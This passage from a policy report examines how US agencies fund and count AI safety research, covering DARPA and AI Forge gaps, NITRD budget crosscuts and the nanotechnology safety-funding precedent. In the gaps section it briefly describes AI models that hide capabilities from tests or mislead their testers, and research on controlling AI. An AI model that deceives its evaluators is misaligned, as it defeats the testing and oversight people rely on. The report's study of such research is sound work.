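Companies received 23% of AI grants, compared with 6% of grants in all other fields. Of the roughly three fifths of these companies whose size Schoeberl and Dohmen could find, 78% had 100 employees or fewer. The agencies that gave the largest shares of their AI grants to companies were mostly military. This probably affects the research topics, because a small company working for the Navy has to deliver something the Navy can use, while a professor with an NSF grant can publish a general result.

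Repeat winners made up 61% of AI grant recipients, which Schoeberl and Dohmen attribute partly to the working relationships that grants create. The figure for all fields together was 70%, but the difference doesn't prove that AI is easier for newcomers, because researchers have more chances to win twice across all of science than in a single field.

The study is less useful for tracking safety research than its size suggests. The database has no category for safety research, and its AI category also includes image processing. Agencies report their grants in very different ways. A count of grants can also miss much of what DARPA funds. Its call for DICE, for example, offers contracts, cooperative agreements and two kinds of more flexible agreement, but no grants.

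### Where the gaps are

The next table shows how well these funders cover seven safety questions. A question is "covered" if at least one current programme makes it a main aim, "thin" if it is only one topic, or part of one, within a broader programme, and "empty" if none of the five programmes includes it as a topic. The NSF column gives the older estimates, and "not counted" means the analysts had no separate category for the question.

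| Question | DARPA alone | AI Forge | NSF, 2018–2022 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | SABER | One of its main research areas | About 6% of AI money | Covered |
| Interpretability | A tool in DICE | One of its main research areas | About 2% of AI money | Covered |
| Capability evaluation | AIQ | Several topics | Not counted | Covered |
| Deceptive behaviour | Rogue agents and false messages in DICE | Part of a topic on evaluation | Not counted | Thin |
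| Oversight of systems more capable than their overseers | No programme found | Checking AI's scientific results | Not counted | Thin |
| Multi-agent risk | DICE | One topic in the first round | Not counted | Covered for agents on one team |
| Alignment theory | No programme found | Asks for techniques, not theory | Not counted | Empty |

Testing for deception differs from testing for capability because a model may be able to do something and hide it. AIQ could in principle guarantee that a model can write working computer viruses, but not that it will reveal this ability in a test. DARPA addresses deception in one of the fifteen challenges in AI Forge's first round. There it asks for tests that stay ahead of agents able to recognise them, and for red teams that look for deception and drifting goals. The challenge also covers rare catastrophic failures and realistic test environments, so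 a team could answer it well without studying deception.

Oversight of more capable systems is getting more attention. In the first round, DARPA asked how people could judge an AI system's scientific work when it was beyond their expertise. It suggested combining expert opinion with AI judges and testing whether the judges were reliable. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the front page of the programme's website, lists nine topics for the second round, including verifying the scientific results of systems that exceed human expertise and controlling AI that does research on its own. NSF describes the control research as groundwork for keeping people in charge of future, more capable systems.

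Science is a relatively easy place to start because a proof or a repeated experiment can often show who was right. It is much harder to tell whether an AI system was right when it advises a general or runs a company's finances. The decision may be impossible to reverse by the time the outcome is clear, and nobody can repeat the same situation to test different advice.

The label for multi-agent risk is also broader than the work it covers. The agents in DICE may come from different makers, but they all serve one mission. AI Forge's first round had a topic on groups of agents in which an enemy has taken over some members. Neither is aimed at what happens when agents working for rival companies bargain or trade with one another, where no single commander could set the rules.

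Alignment theorists try to explain why training gives a model one goal rather than another. DARPA names this problem in its challenge on steerability, but it asks for models that recognise their own uncertainty and stop to ask a person for guidance, along with tests to prove that they do. Such models would be useful even if nobody understood why they worked. None of the five programmes asks for a theory, which would have to predict when the models would stop working.

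Even a topic on the list may get no projects. A university can submit only one proposal per AI Forge round, on one challenge, according to GovSignals' *About AI Forge*. A university with groups working on both backdoors and deception would have to pick one. A topic with few specialists could be passed over at almost every university before the governing council saw any proposals. GovSignals, which operates the website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

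Conversely, money can be available where there is no safety programme. One of DARPA's technical offices took short proposals on "transformative AI" until November 1, 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence* (2025). A team with a good idea about deceptive models could have applied.

Some spending is secret. DARPA requested $974.0 million for a single project in its advanced technology budget for fiscal 2026, according to Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026). HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* says the project contains classified programmes, which public budget documents do not explain. Most of the money presumably has nothing to do with AI safety, but even 2% of it would be more than $19 million, about as much as NSF used to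 spend in a year on its dedicated programmes for trustworthy AI.

### Are the gaps neglected?

A safety question's lack of public funding matters most if experts think the question is important and nobody else is paying for work on it. DARPA's 2026 guide to AI Forge is one list of priorities, but it concentrates on military users' needs.

A research agenda from the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences starts with the more general question of how a model becomes misaligned. It lists two causes, goal misspecification, which is also in DARPA's guide, and underspecification, where the objective is correct but incomplete, so many different models would satisfy it.

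Suppose a company trains an AI agent to choose suppliers, and in all its training examples the cheapest supplier is also the most reliable. An agent that has learned to look for low prices and one that has learned to look for reliability will make identical choices on those examples. The company finds out which one it has only when a cheap supplier turns out to be unreliable. More examples of the same kind would not help, because both agents would get them right. Schmidt Sciences says the result depends partly on a model's "inductive biases", its built-in tendency to prefer some solutions to others. Identifying those tendencies is a job for alignment theory, and the military programmes do almost none of this work.

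The agenda also includes failures of evaluation and the problem of keeping control of systems more capable than their supervisors. DARPA's list includes the control problem too. Two funders with very different purposes have therefore chosen a question that receives little public funding, which is better evidence of neglect than either list alone. The evidence is still fairly weak, because both lists describe what the organisations want to fund and neither ranks its questions. A survey that made researchers choose between topics would be more convincing.

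Philanthropy already funds work on some of the gaps. According to its *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, Schmidt Sciences supports work on risks that arise when AI systems interact and on oversight of AI with superhuman capabilities in settings where people cannot directly check whether an answer is correct or safe. Its projects include studies of trust between agents, tests for deception and how agents behave over long periods. Another studies whether a model's ability to combine familiar skills in new ways could set an upper limit on how dangerous it is. The project titles do not show how much money each receives, so it is hard to tell whether the gaps are closing or only have one or two people working on them.

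It is even harder to say what companies are neglecting. DARPA argues that its challenges lack a commercial payoff, but it gives no figures for what companies spend. The argument is still convincing for some topics. Few commercial customers need an agent that can work across several levels of military secrecy without leaking anything. The argument is weaker for steerability, since anyone who sells AI agents wants them to follow instructions. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all published research on interpretability and on deception by their own models. DARPA hopes that companies will take over the work once universities have shown that it can succeed.

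This evidence suggests that the government most neglects alignment theory, followed by oversight of systems that outperform their supervisors. The companies with the best access to the most advanced models already study deception, but they have a reason to keep quiet about what they find. A publicly funded university team would have less to lose by reporting that a popular model had misled its testers, if the company gave the team enough access to find out.

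## NITRD: counting computing research in common categories

The NITRD program publishes a yearly budget crosscut of the government's computing research, which is probably the first place to look for an official total for federal AI safety research. The fiscal 2026 crosscut lists $2.8 billion for AI research but has no figure for safety. Some agencies appear to have calculated their share of the $2.8 billion with fixed percentages, so the crosscut might not reflect a real change in what scientists study.

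### A programme with no research budget

Congress set up the NITRD programme in 1991 to keep the United States ahead in supercomputing. Congress has renewed and expanded it three times, most recently in 2017, and it now covers nearly all unclassified federal computing research.

A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council oversees the work. A coordination office with 17 staff organises meetings and compiles the budget report. Research programme managers from different agencies also meet in 11 working groups, generally once a month. These numbers come from the *Review of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Program* (2024) by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of scientists and business leaders from outside government. The law requires an outside review of NITRD every three years.

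Each agency decides which of its projects belong to the programme and reports what it spends on them. NITRD has no appropriation of its own, so each agency also pays part of the coordination office's costs. The payment depends on the agency's past NITRD spending, so an agency that reports more can owe more.

### How agencies make the crosscut

Each year agencies sort their computing research into 12 program component areas, using different methods. NSF reports the entire budget of its computing directorate. At NIH and in parts of the Defense Department, individual offices decide which pieces of their budgets fit. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2013) found that the results could be inconsistent even within one agency, because they depended on the judgment of whoever did the reporting.

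The coordination office adds up the agencies' figures, and the tables go to Congress as a supplement to the President's budget. NSTC's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) has lines for 24 agencies and offices, which together requested $7.8 billion. Nobody controls the total, because each line comes out of a separate budget.

The next table gives the request for each category, in millions of dollars, and the part that agencies count as AI research.

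| Category | Requested for 2026 | Counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 1,834.0 | 1,834.0 | 100% |
| High-capability computing infrastructure and applications | 1,429.8 | 153.1 | 11% |
| Large-scale data | 1,073.4 | 416.7 | 39% |
| Electronics | 1,071.3 | 2.3 | Under 1% |
| Communication networks | 572.2 | 41.0 | 7% |
| Cybersecurity and privacy | 502.9 | 65.6 | 13% |
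| Human interaction with computers | 367.0 | 97.1 | 26% |
| Research on high-capability computers | 282.0 | 77.3 | 27% |
| Robotics and autonomous systems | 278.7 | 26.3 | 9% |
| Software | 178.3 | 53.6 | 30% |
| Education and workforce | 151.0 | 42.6 | 28% |
| Networked physical systems | 91.5 | 13.1 | 14% |
| Total | 7,832.1 | 2,822.8 | 36% |

Agencies reported $1,834.0 million in the AI category, for work that is mainly about AI. They also reported that $988.8 million of the work in the other 11 categories supports or advances AI. For example, an NIH project that uses machine learning to search medical records could be in the large-scale data category and still count partly as AI. The two amounts add up to the $2.8 billion that NSTC reports for AI. NITRD's $7.8 billion total already includes the $988.8 million under the other categories, so counting it as AI doesn't increase the total.

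Including AI work from other categories changes which agency seems to lead federal AI research. In the AI category alone, NSF ranks first with $412.0 million and NIH fifth with $171.9 million. With the other categories included, NIH has $748.2 million, more than the Defense Department's $636.1 million (including DARPA) and NSF's $516.7 million. The combined figures alone could make NIH look like the government's main developer of AI, although much of its work probably uses AI to study disease.

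The figures were also out of date when they were published. The supplement appeared in May 2026, a year after the request it describes and more than seven months into the fiscal year. By then Congress had passed most of the bills that fund research, but the supplement still uses the request. It shows AI research funding falling from $4.2 billion in 2025 to $2.8 billion in 2026, but the first figure is based on what Congress provided and the second on what the President requested. NITRD used to be quicker. NSTC's *Supplement to the President's Budget for Fiscal Year 2010* (2009) came out in May 2009, more than four months before that fiscal year began.

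### Where safety research goes

None of the 12 categories, and no line within them, is for safety. NSTC describes the AI category under six headings and gives no amounts for any of them. Interpretability, controllability and steerability appear in a single sentence under security, next to defences against cyberattacks. Robustness is mentioned briefly under next-generation research. Evaluation falls under standards, where one stated purpose is to make sure AI is widely adopted. The supplement uses the word "alignment" several times, always to mean matching programmes or spending to the government's priorities.

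Some safety research may not be counted as AI. DARPA's SABER programme, which attacks military AI to find its weaknesses, could reasonably go under AI or cybersecurity. DARPA requested $241.8 million for AI and $195.6 million for cybersecurity, and it counted none of the cybersecurity money as AI. If it put SABER under cybersecurity, the programme is missing from the $2.8 billion AI total.

Agencies could report AI safety research separately if asked, as they already do for advanced wireless research. A table in the supplement separates $173.6 million of wireless research from the networks category and shows how much each agency contributed over three years.

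### Percentages that do not change

NIH's figures for AI in other categories appear to come from a formula. The table shows NIH's spending on large-scale data, in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Large-scale data | Part counted as AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | 1,328.4 | 535.2 | 40.3% |
| 2025, estimated | 1,323.2 | 533.1 | 40.3% |
| 2026, requested | 802.3 | 323.2 | 40.3% |

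AI's share also stays constant in nearly all of NIH's categories. In all three years, AI makes up 37.7% of the agency's work on human interaction with computers and 24.3% of its work on computing infrastructure and applications. So many separate projects are unlikely to produce the same shares three years in a row by chance. The 2026 figures are the best evidence because they are a request, made before NIH could have known which new projects it would fund.

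Most likely, NIH worked out each percentage once and then multiplied it by each year's budget. This is an inference, since NSTC does not describe the method, and NIH may have based the original percentages on a careful study of its grants. But a fixed percentage would not reflect later changes in what NIH funds. If NIH spent another $10 million on a data project, its reported AI research would rise by $4.03 million whether the project was entirely about AI or was a medical database with no AI in it.

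NSF seems to have used round percentages. For 2026 it counted almost exactly 20% of its work on networks as AI, 30% of cybersecurity, 40% of human interaction and 50% of robotics. The percentages change from year to year, mostly in steps of ten points, and the cybersecurity share fell from 40% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Ten points of the 2025 cybersecurity budget is $11.0 million, about as much as the first awards from NSF's dedicated safety programme.

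NIH and NSF account for 69% of the $988.8 million, so these two methods largely determine that part of the count. If an agency started a safety programme of ordinary size, the AI total would change by less than the rounding error.

### Computers counted as computing research

In its 2010 review, *Designing a Digital Future*, PCAST concluded that the country was investing far less in computing research than the crosscut suggested, because agencies were counting computers and databases that served research in other fields. About $1.5 billion of the $4.3 billion total was in a category for high-end computing infrastructure and applications, and PCAST attributed a large portion of that category to equipment for other sciences.

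Other categories had the same problem. An expert at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, which does research for the White House, read the abstracts of NIH's 100 largest NITRD awards for 2009, looking for anything that would advance computing itself, such as a new simulation method.

| Expert's judgment | Awards | Value ($ million) | Share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advances computing | 4 | 10.9 | 2% |
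| Borderline | 14 | 52.1 | 9% |
| No computing research | 77 | 497.2 | 86% |
| No abstract available | 5 | 14.7 | 3% |

One award of $250.4 million made up almost half the money, and the expert put it in the group with no computing research. Without that award, the group still made up more than three quarters of the remaining money.

The 100 awards made up roughly half of the total NIH reported. The other half may have contained more real computing research, because the largest awards are the most likely to fund shared facilities. PCAST chose NIH only because its records were open enough to check. The panel thought NSF's figures were reasonably accurate but suspected that many other agencies had made similar mistakes.

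PCAST attributed the errors to confusion about what counted as computing research, and it considered the infrastructure valuable in its own right. But neither the coordination office nor the subcommittee checked what agencies reported. Congress might see a large total and wrongly think the research was well funded. David Shaw, who co-chaired the review, said in PCAST's press release, "We're investing less than we think, and less than we need." A large official figure for AI safety could mislead Congress in the same way if most of the money went to ordinary software testing.

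NITRD's reported budget can also grow when more offices report their existing research. NITRD cited the addition of two Energy Department offices, for nuclear energy and fossil energy, as one reason its budget changed in fiscal 2009. The total budget grew from a request of $3.1 billion for fiscal 2008 to an estimated $11.6 billion for 2025, not adjusted for inflation. About $0.9 billion of the 2025 figure came from agencies and offices with no line in the 2008 table, and some of them had surely been doing computing research before they joined.

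NIH's line in the NITRD crosscut rose from a request of $418 million for 2008 to roughly $1 billion within two years. It is unclear how much of the increase was new work. In 2024, PCAST attributed NIH's top place in the crosscut partly to its skill at using keywords to find grants that fit NITRD's categories.

### Why the count was hard to fix

PCAST recommended in 2010 that agencies report spending on computing infrastructure for other fields separately from computing research. By 2013 they had not done so. PCAST explained that many agencies organised their budgets around mission tasks and answered to different congressional committees, so they had little reason to single out computing. Some agencies said they could not separate infrastructure from research, and others did not have spending records in a usable electronic form.

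Agencies also had a reason to interpret the categories narrowly, because their dues depended on what they reported. The coordination office was funded by those dues, so it had a reason to define the categories broadly. The NIH review shows that the crosscut could be far too high, but an agency could also have left out real research to lower its dues. PCAST concluded that better tables would not be enough and recommended combining the numbers with expert judgment.

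Eleven years later the panel still could not tell whether NIH's money for large-scale data went to research on data systems or to health research that used them. PCAST proposed splitting each category into four parts: research that advances the technology, research that uses it, new infrastructure, and the cost of running infrastructure. Agencies that found this too much work could begin by separating the first part from the rest. The panel also wanted to replace the 12 categories, which it thought reflected the computing of a decade earlier. The supplement for fiscal 2026, published 17 months later, keeps the same 12 categories and does not divide them in either of the ways PCAST proposed.

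The difference between advancing a technology and using it would matter a great deal when counting safety research. A scientist who develops a better way to find hidden goals in a model is doing interpretability research, while a doctor who uses an existing interpretability tool to check how a model reads X-rays is doing medical research. If both were counted together, reported interpretability spending could rise quickly just because more doctors were using the tools.

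### What the working groups changed

The evidence that NITRD's meetings are useful is better than the evidence that its tables are. PCAST's 2007 review, *Leadership Under Challenge*, describes programme managers who review grant proposals for one another's agencies and attend one another's research meetings, and reports that these contacts often led to formal joint work. In 2010 the leaders of the groups repeatedly told PCAST how useful the meetings were, and in 2024 agencies said that their dues were worth paying. However, all of this evidence comes from participants, who tend to judge their own meetings favourably.

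The coordination has also had some concrete results. NSTC's supplement for fiscal 2010 lists a project in which DARPA, the Energy Department and the National Security Agency were developing prototype supercomputers together. It also describes six agencies and offices that used a shared research agenda to coordinate their funding for research on file systems, the software that stores and retrieves data.

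The best example is cyber-physical systems, in which computers control equipment such as aircraft or medical devices. In 2004 a NITRD group began a series of workshops to help shape a national research agenda for them. In 2007 PCAST listed the subject among four that should get larger funding increases than the rest. By 2010 NSF, DARPA and industry were involved in new research programmes, and PCAST credited relationships that officials had formed through NITRD. Coordination seems to have changed what agencies funded here, although PCAST's own advice to the President must have helped.

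According to PCAST, most members of the groups were too junior to commit their agency's money, and many were volunteers whose bosses did not consider NITRD work when judging their performance. The subcommittee above them met three times a year, for less than a day each time. The panel wrote that NITRD "has few carrots to offer, and few sticks to employ". In 2007 it had asked for a way to pay jointly for projects too large to divide among agencies, and suggested that senior officials might have to be involved.

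From 2008 NITRD added "senior steering groups", whose members ranked higher and usually had some say over budgets. In 2013 PCAST checked what had happened in the areas where it had recommended more research in 2010. The next table compares PCAST's findings with the groups that existed by 2012.

| Area | Senior steering group | Progress since 2010, according to PCAST |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Notable |
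| Health information technology | Yes | Notable |
| Large-scale data | Yes | Notable |
| Cyber-physical systems | Yes | Notable |
| Wireless spectrum | Yes | Some new investment |
| Energy and transport | No | Modest |
| Privacy | No | No coordinated effort |
| Educational technology | No | No joint work apparent |
| Long-term supercomputing research | No | No joint plan |

The areas with a senior group did better, but the groups may not be the reason. NITRD tended to create them where the White House already wanted action. The one for cybersecurity, for example, followed a presidential initiative. The one for cyber-physical systems started only in 2012, after much of the progress in that area. Still, the case of supercomputing suggests that an ordinary working group was not enough. Supercomputing was NITRD's original subject and had such a group for years, yet the agencies had no joint plan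 for long-term research on it.

Privacy is the closest parallel to a neglected safety question. Many agencies needed to know how to use personal data without exposing the people it described, but PCAST found that none had primary responsibility for the research, because privacy arose as a by-product of their other work. PCAST called for a joint programme in 2010 and 2013. By 2024 NITRD had a working group on privacy and a budget category that combined it with cybersecurity.

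The crosscut has no separate figure for privacy research, so it is hard to say whether agencies also did more of it. The only sign of growth is a rise that the Federation of American Scientists found in its sample of NSF's AI grants.

NITRD has had an AI working group since fiscal 2020. But President Biden's 20,000-word executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, mentioned OSTP 21 times and did not mention NITRD. PCAST called this an oversight and listed six other bodies and projects that were part of the government's response to AI, including a select committee on AI and a proposed council of agencies' chief AI officers. A group that wanted to promote alignment research through NITRD would have to compete with all of these for officials' attention.

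### What a separate line for safety could change

A line for AI safety would be easy to add, but it would need a strict definition. Otherwise agencies under pressure to show safety spending could relabel ordinary work on reliable software, much as some agencies misreported their nanotechnology safety research. The best protection would be a public list of the projects behind each figure, so that outsiders could repeat the expert's check of NIH's awards. PCAST asked for such a database in 2010, and by 2024 the coordination office was planning an online inventory. The supplement has become less informative. The fiscal 2010 edition described agencies' plans under each category, while the 2026 edition consists mostly of general descriptions and tables.

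With a good definition and a list of projects, Congress could see that agencies were spending, say, $80 million on robustness and nothing on alignment theory. OMB's budget examiners could ask agencies why, and a philanthropy could fund the missing work. Researchers could tell whether an increase in the total came from new projects or from relabeling old ones.

The agencies, like those in the three-agency illustration, would have little reason to respond. A working group might persuade one of them to start a small programme, as seems to have happened with cyber-physical systems, if someone in the group could commit money. Otherwise, an agency would have a reason to raise its spending on alignment theory above zero only if OMB or Congress considered that research part of the agency's job.

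## NNI: a shared strategy without a shared budget

The National Nanotechnology Initiative gave federal agencies common goals, common budget categories and a working group on the technology's risks, but no money for research. In fiscal 2010, agencies reported spending about 2.4 times as much on research into those risks as they had in 2006. Auditors questioned whether some of the projects belonged in that category, but spending grew just as fast without them. Most of the increase came from agencies already responsible for health or the environment. That makes the example less encouraging for AI safety, which is not the main job of any agency with a large research budget.

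### Goals, committees and separate budgets

Officials from several agencies began meeting informally about nanotechnology in 1996. They drafted a plan for a national initiative in 1999, and President Clinton included it in the budget request for fiscal 2001. Congress gave eight agencies $464 million for the research that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2015). Funding peaked at $1.9 billion in 2010 and fell to about $1.5 billion by 2015.

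As with NITRD, officials calculate the NNI total by adding up spending from the agencies' separate budgets. A subcommittee of the National Science and Technology Council coordinates the work. In 2006 it met monthly, usually with 40 to 60 people. Smaller working groups dealt with health and environmental risks, manufacturing, links with industry and communication with the public. Member agencies also pay for a coordination office, which received $3.0 million in fiscal 2013, about 0.2% of what they spent on the research.

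The subcommittee's 2004 plan set four goals: do world-class research, turn it into products, train workers and build facilities, and develop the technology responsibly. It also sorted the research into seven program component areas. Six covered discovering and using nanotechnology, and the seventh its effects on society, including its risks.

A 2003 law required a new strategic plan and an outside review every three years. It authorised spending at only five agencies, leaving out the Defense Department and NIH. Those authorisations ended after fiscal 2008. The House voted 407 to 6 to renew the law, but the Senate did not act. The research continued because each agency paid for it from its ordinary appropriations, so having no budget of its own helped the initiative survive.

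### How much of the early growth was new

NNI spending rose by about $140 million, or 30%, between fiscal 2001 and 2002. Some members of the coordinating subcommittee attributed 25% to 30% of the increase, or about $35 million to $42 million, to agencies reclassifying or reallocating money they already had, according to the National Research Council's review *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002).

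The estimate combines money for existing projects relabelled as nanotechnology with money moved from other research. For example, NASA might report an existing project on heat-resistant coatings as nanotechnology without changing the research, or it might end that project to pay for one on carbon nanotubes. Relabelling could account for all of the $35 million to $42 million or for very little of it.

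Existing budgets seem to have supplied a much larger share of the next increase. The President requested another $105 million for 2003, and officials told the National Research Council that only NSF and NIH had new money in their increases. Those two increases totaled $24 million, so more than three quarters of the growth would have come from money agencies already had.

Agencies also changed their figures later. The council estimated $604.9 million for 2002, but the Congressional Research Service's table of actual spending lists a total of $697 million. NIST's figure rose from $38 million to $77 million. Congress had already passed most of the year's appropriations when the council made its estimate, so NIST probably either moved money into nanotechnology or counted more of its existing work.

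In 2013 the Defense Department's figure fell from $426 million to $170 million, accounting for most of that year's drop in the NNI total. The totals don't show whether the department cut its research or counted it differently.

Some of the money clearly paid for new facilities. By 2006 the Energy Department was developing five nanotechnology centres open to outside scientists, at a cost of $60 million to $80 million each, according to the National Academies' *A Review of the National Nanotechnology Initiative*. It is hard to describe new centres as existing work under a new label, although the department might have built some of them without the NNI.

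Researchers could also relabel their work. The official definition of nanotechnology covers research at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres that uses the unusual properties of matter at that size. Many chemists, biologists and chip designers already worked at this scale. A chemist who had long studied how tiny gold particles speed up reactions could call the next proposal nanotechnology without changing the experiments. If NSF funded it, reported nanotechnology spending would rise without any misreporting by the agency.

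The totals can't show how often scientists relabeled their work as nanotechnology. To find out, an auditor would have to compare their proposals with their earlier papers. Large grants for AI safety could tempt researchers to relabel their work too.

### The closest precedent for AI safety

The NNI's counterpart to AI safety research is its research on the environmental, health and safety (EHS) risks of nanotechnology. A trade association and an advocacy group told auditors that companies had little reason to pay for this research because it brought in no revenue.

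The risks of nanotechnology depended on the material and how people used it, so nobody could assess them in general. Government scientists concluded that very fine titanium dioxide might cause cancer in workers who inhaled it. In sunscreen, however, it was unlikely to get far into the skin. Similarly, testing an AI model as a chatbot may reveal little about how it behaves when it controls a company's computers.

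In fiscal 2006, agencies reported $37.7 million in EHS research, about 3% of NNI spending. According to GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2008), the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which studies workplace hazards, reported that all of its nanotechnology budget went to EHS research, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reported 82%. NSF reported only 6%, but its nanotechnology budget was so large that it provided more than half of the EHS research funding.

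### What the auditors found

GAO audited the EHS figures twice. For the 2008 audit, its staff examined all 119 projects that five agencies had reported as EHS research in fiscal 2006. These agencies accounted for 96% of the reported money. A project counted only if its main subject was the risks of nanotechnology. The auditors read project abstracts and grant applications independently of one another, then discussed doubtful cases with agency officials and revised their judgments if the officials had good evidence.

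The auditors rejected 22 of the 119 projects, and those 22 had received about $7 million of the $37 million. Many of them used nanotechnology to solve other environmental or safety problems. NSF, for example, had included research on better water filters, and NIOSH had included sensors for toxic gases in workplaces. Neither kind of research would show whether the nanomaterials themselves were dangerous.

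GAO's *Nanotechnology* (2012) repeated the exercise for fiscal 2010. It covered the same five agencies plus the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which together accounted for 93% of reported EHS money. For 43 of the 236 projects, the auditors could not tell whether risk was the main subject. Those 43 had received about $15 million of roughly $90 million. The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars.

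| Agency | Reported, 2006 | Doubtful, 2006 | Reported, 2010 | Doubtful, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 21.1 | 6.4 | 27.1 | 10.0 |
| NIH | 5.6 | 0 | 27.7 | 1.3 |
| NIOSH | 4.3 | 0.1 | 9.8 | 0.1 |
| EPA | 3.6 | 0 | 17.6 | 0.8 |
| NIST | 2.4 | 0 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| FDA | Not included | Not included | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | Not included | Not included | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 37.0 | 6.5 | 91.4 | 15.5 |

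"Doubtful" means slightly different things in the two years. In 2008 GAO decided that the 22 projects were not mainly about risk, while in 2012 it said only that it was unclear whether the 43 were. The totals also differ a little from the NNI's published figures, partly because agencies had updated their data.

The next table compares growth with and without the doubtful projects, again in millions of dollars.

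| What is counted | 2006 | 2010 | 2010 as a multiple of 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI's published total | 37.7 | 90.2 | 2.4 |
| Published total without doubtful projects | 31.2 | 74.7 | 2.4 |
| The five agencies in both audits | 37.0 | 85.6 | 2.3 |
| The same five without doubtful projects | 30.5 | 71.6 | 2.3 |

Mislabelling therefore made the published figures overstate EHS spending by about a fifth in both years, but it barely affected the growth rate they showed.

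Inflation and temporary stimulus money did exaggerate the growth. After adjusting for inflation, the published total grew 2.1 times rather than 2.4 times. NIH's 2010 figure in the audit includes about $8 million in temporary funding from the 2009 economic stimulus law. Without that money, the five agencies' spending on projects clearly about risk grew about 2.1 times, before adjusting for inflation.

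Some of the growth in the published total also came from counting more agencies. FDA's spending first appeared in the NNI's tables for 2009, at $6.5 million. But FDA had already carried out 15 projects on the risks of nanomaterials between 2004 and 2007, using its operating funds.

NIH and EPA, the agencies responsible for health and the environment, provided about four fifths of the growth in clear EHS research at the five agencies. NSF, which has the broadest mission, had supplied most of the early money, but its funding for this research grew from $14.7 million to $17.1 million, roughly in line with inflation. AI safety has no close equivalent of NIH or EPA. CAISI has the most similar mission, but it is far smaller than either agency.

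The audits do not show why NIH and EPA spent more. The working group on risks may have persuaded them, but public concern was growing too, and more products containing nanomaterials were on sale. GAO also did not check whether each project was new, or whether NIH had become better at finding relevant grants in its records.

### Why projects ended up in the wrong category

A change in the NNI's categories caused many of the errors in the 2006 figures. Until 2004 the NNI had a category for using nanotechnology to improve the environment, under which NSF funded research such as cleaning polluted soil. The categories introduced in 2005 had no equivalent. Officials at NSF and NIOSH told GAO that they put these projects under EHS because no other category fit better.

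A category for AI safety could likewise attract projects that use AI to make something else safer, such as spotting dangerous faults in bridges.

The White House made the problem worse by requiring research to be "primarily" directed at risks without explaining how to judge this. In 2012 NSF officials told GAO that they had reported any project with some relevance to risk. Studies of new nanotechnology drugs were particularly hard to classify because researchers normally examine a drug's safety and effectiveness at the same time.

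Agencies also differed in how they counted projects that were only partly about EHS. NSF and NIST reported only the share of a project's cost that they thought belonged under EHS, while NIH assigned each project's whole cost to one category. NIOSH and FDA reported all their nanotechnology research as EHS because they considered it part of their safety missions. A $1 million project that was 60% about making a drug work and 40% about whether it is toxic would add $400,000 to EHS spending under NSF's method, nothing under NIH's, and the full $1 million under FDA's.

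OMB's budget staff were unlikely to notice that a grant was for a water filter, because they reviewed each agency's totals rather than its projects. They would have needed project abstracts like the ones GAO used.

The figures also left out relevant research. NIH scientists who developed ways to deliver drugs with nanoparticles learned whether the particles were toxic or built up in the body, but NIH reported this work under other categories because its main purpose was medical. The published figure could therefore have understated the total amount of useful research on risks, even though it included projects that didn't belong.

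### What the working group changed

GAO had a much better opinion of the working group on health and environmental risks than of the spending figures. The group, set up in 2003, brought together 16 agencies, including research funders and product regulators. In 2008, every official GAO interviewed was satisfied with the group, and many thought it unusually effective. They said regulators heard about projects early enough to influence the work.

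Like the praise for NITRD's groups, this comes from participants, but the 2012 audit has more concrete evidence. Agencies began 43 formal joint projects on EHS research between February 2008 and October 2011. Of these, 24 were between federal agencies, and 19 included outsiders such as universities and foreign governments.

One joint project studied the effects of breathing in titanium dioxide from spray cans. The Consumer Product Safety Commission was responsible for the safety of such products, but it had little research money and needed NIOSH's expertise. The commission supplied the product and paid for the testing equipment, and NIOSH ran the tests. Commission officials said discussions in NNI groups helped them find agencies with the right expertise.

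The group had identified this kind of gap. In August 2007 it published 25 research needs, five in each of five fields. GAO compared them with the 97 projects from 2006 that were clearly about risk. Six needs had no project, including how much nanomaterial the public was exposed to from consumer products and whether exposed people were less healthy. Another 19 projects addressed one need, understanding how nanomaterials interact with the body's cells and molecules.

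This comparison cannot show whether agencies ignored the group's priorities, because the agencies had chosen the projects before the list came out. GAO could have tested the list's influence by repeating the count for 2010, but it sorted that year's projects by material instead. Of the 193 projects that were clearly EHS research, 70 studied carbon nanotubes and 60 studied silver. The spray-can study suggests that the group could help fill a gap when an agency already wanted the answer, but there is less evidence that it could interest agencies in a question outside their missions.

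For the 2012 audit, GAO also sent a questionnaire to 223 people outside the federal government, including academics and people from companies, advocacy groups and state governments, and received 138 replies. GAO had chosen people who knew the field or had dealt with the NNI, so their answers do not represent all researchers or companies.

Most respondents who had worked with the agencies found the collaboration useful. Of the 60 who rated joint work with NIOSH, 56 called it generally or very useful. But 77 of the 87 who answered a question about funding said a lack of it made collaboration harder. Some said the government treated EHS research as an afterthought. Others thought too much money went to large, long-running centres and too little to small projects on urgent questions.

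Of the respondents who gave an opinion on the NNI's EHS strategies, 79 out of 98 thought the 2011 strategy addressed the research needs somewhat or very effectively, compared with 54 out of 94 for its 2008 predecessor. Agencies had only just begun to use the 2011 strategy when respondents rated it. One respondent warned that letting agencies decide whether to follow it might not be enough.

### Advice that officials did not take

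GAO, which had also audited federal climate spending, made three recommendations about environmental, health and safety research. In 2008 it asked OSTP to give agencies better instructions for reporting this research. OSTP's director, John Marburger, replied that agencies already had more guidance on this subject than on almost any other. He agreed that accurate figures were desirable in principle but doubted that small errors harmed coordination.

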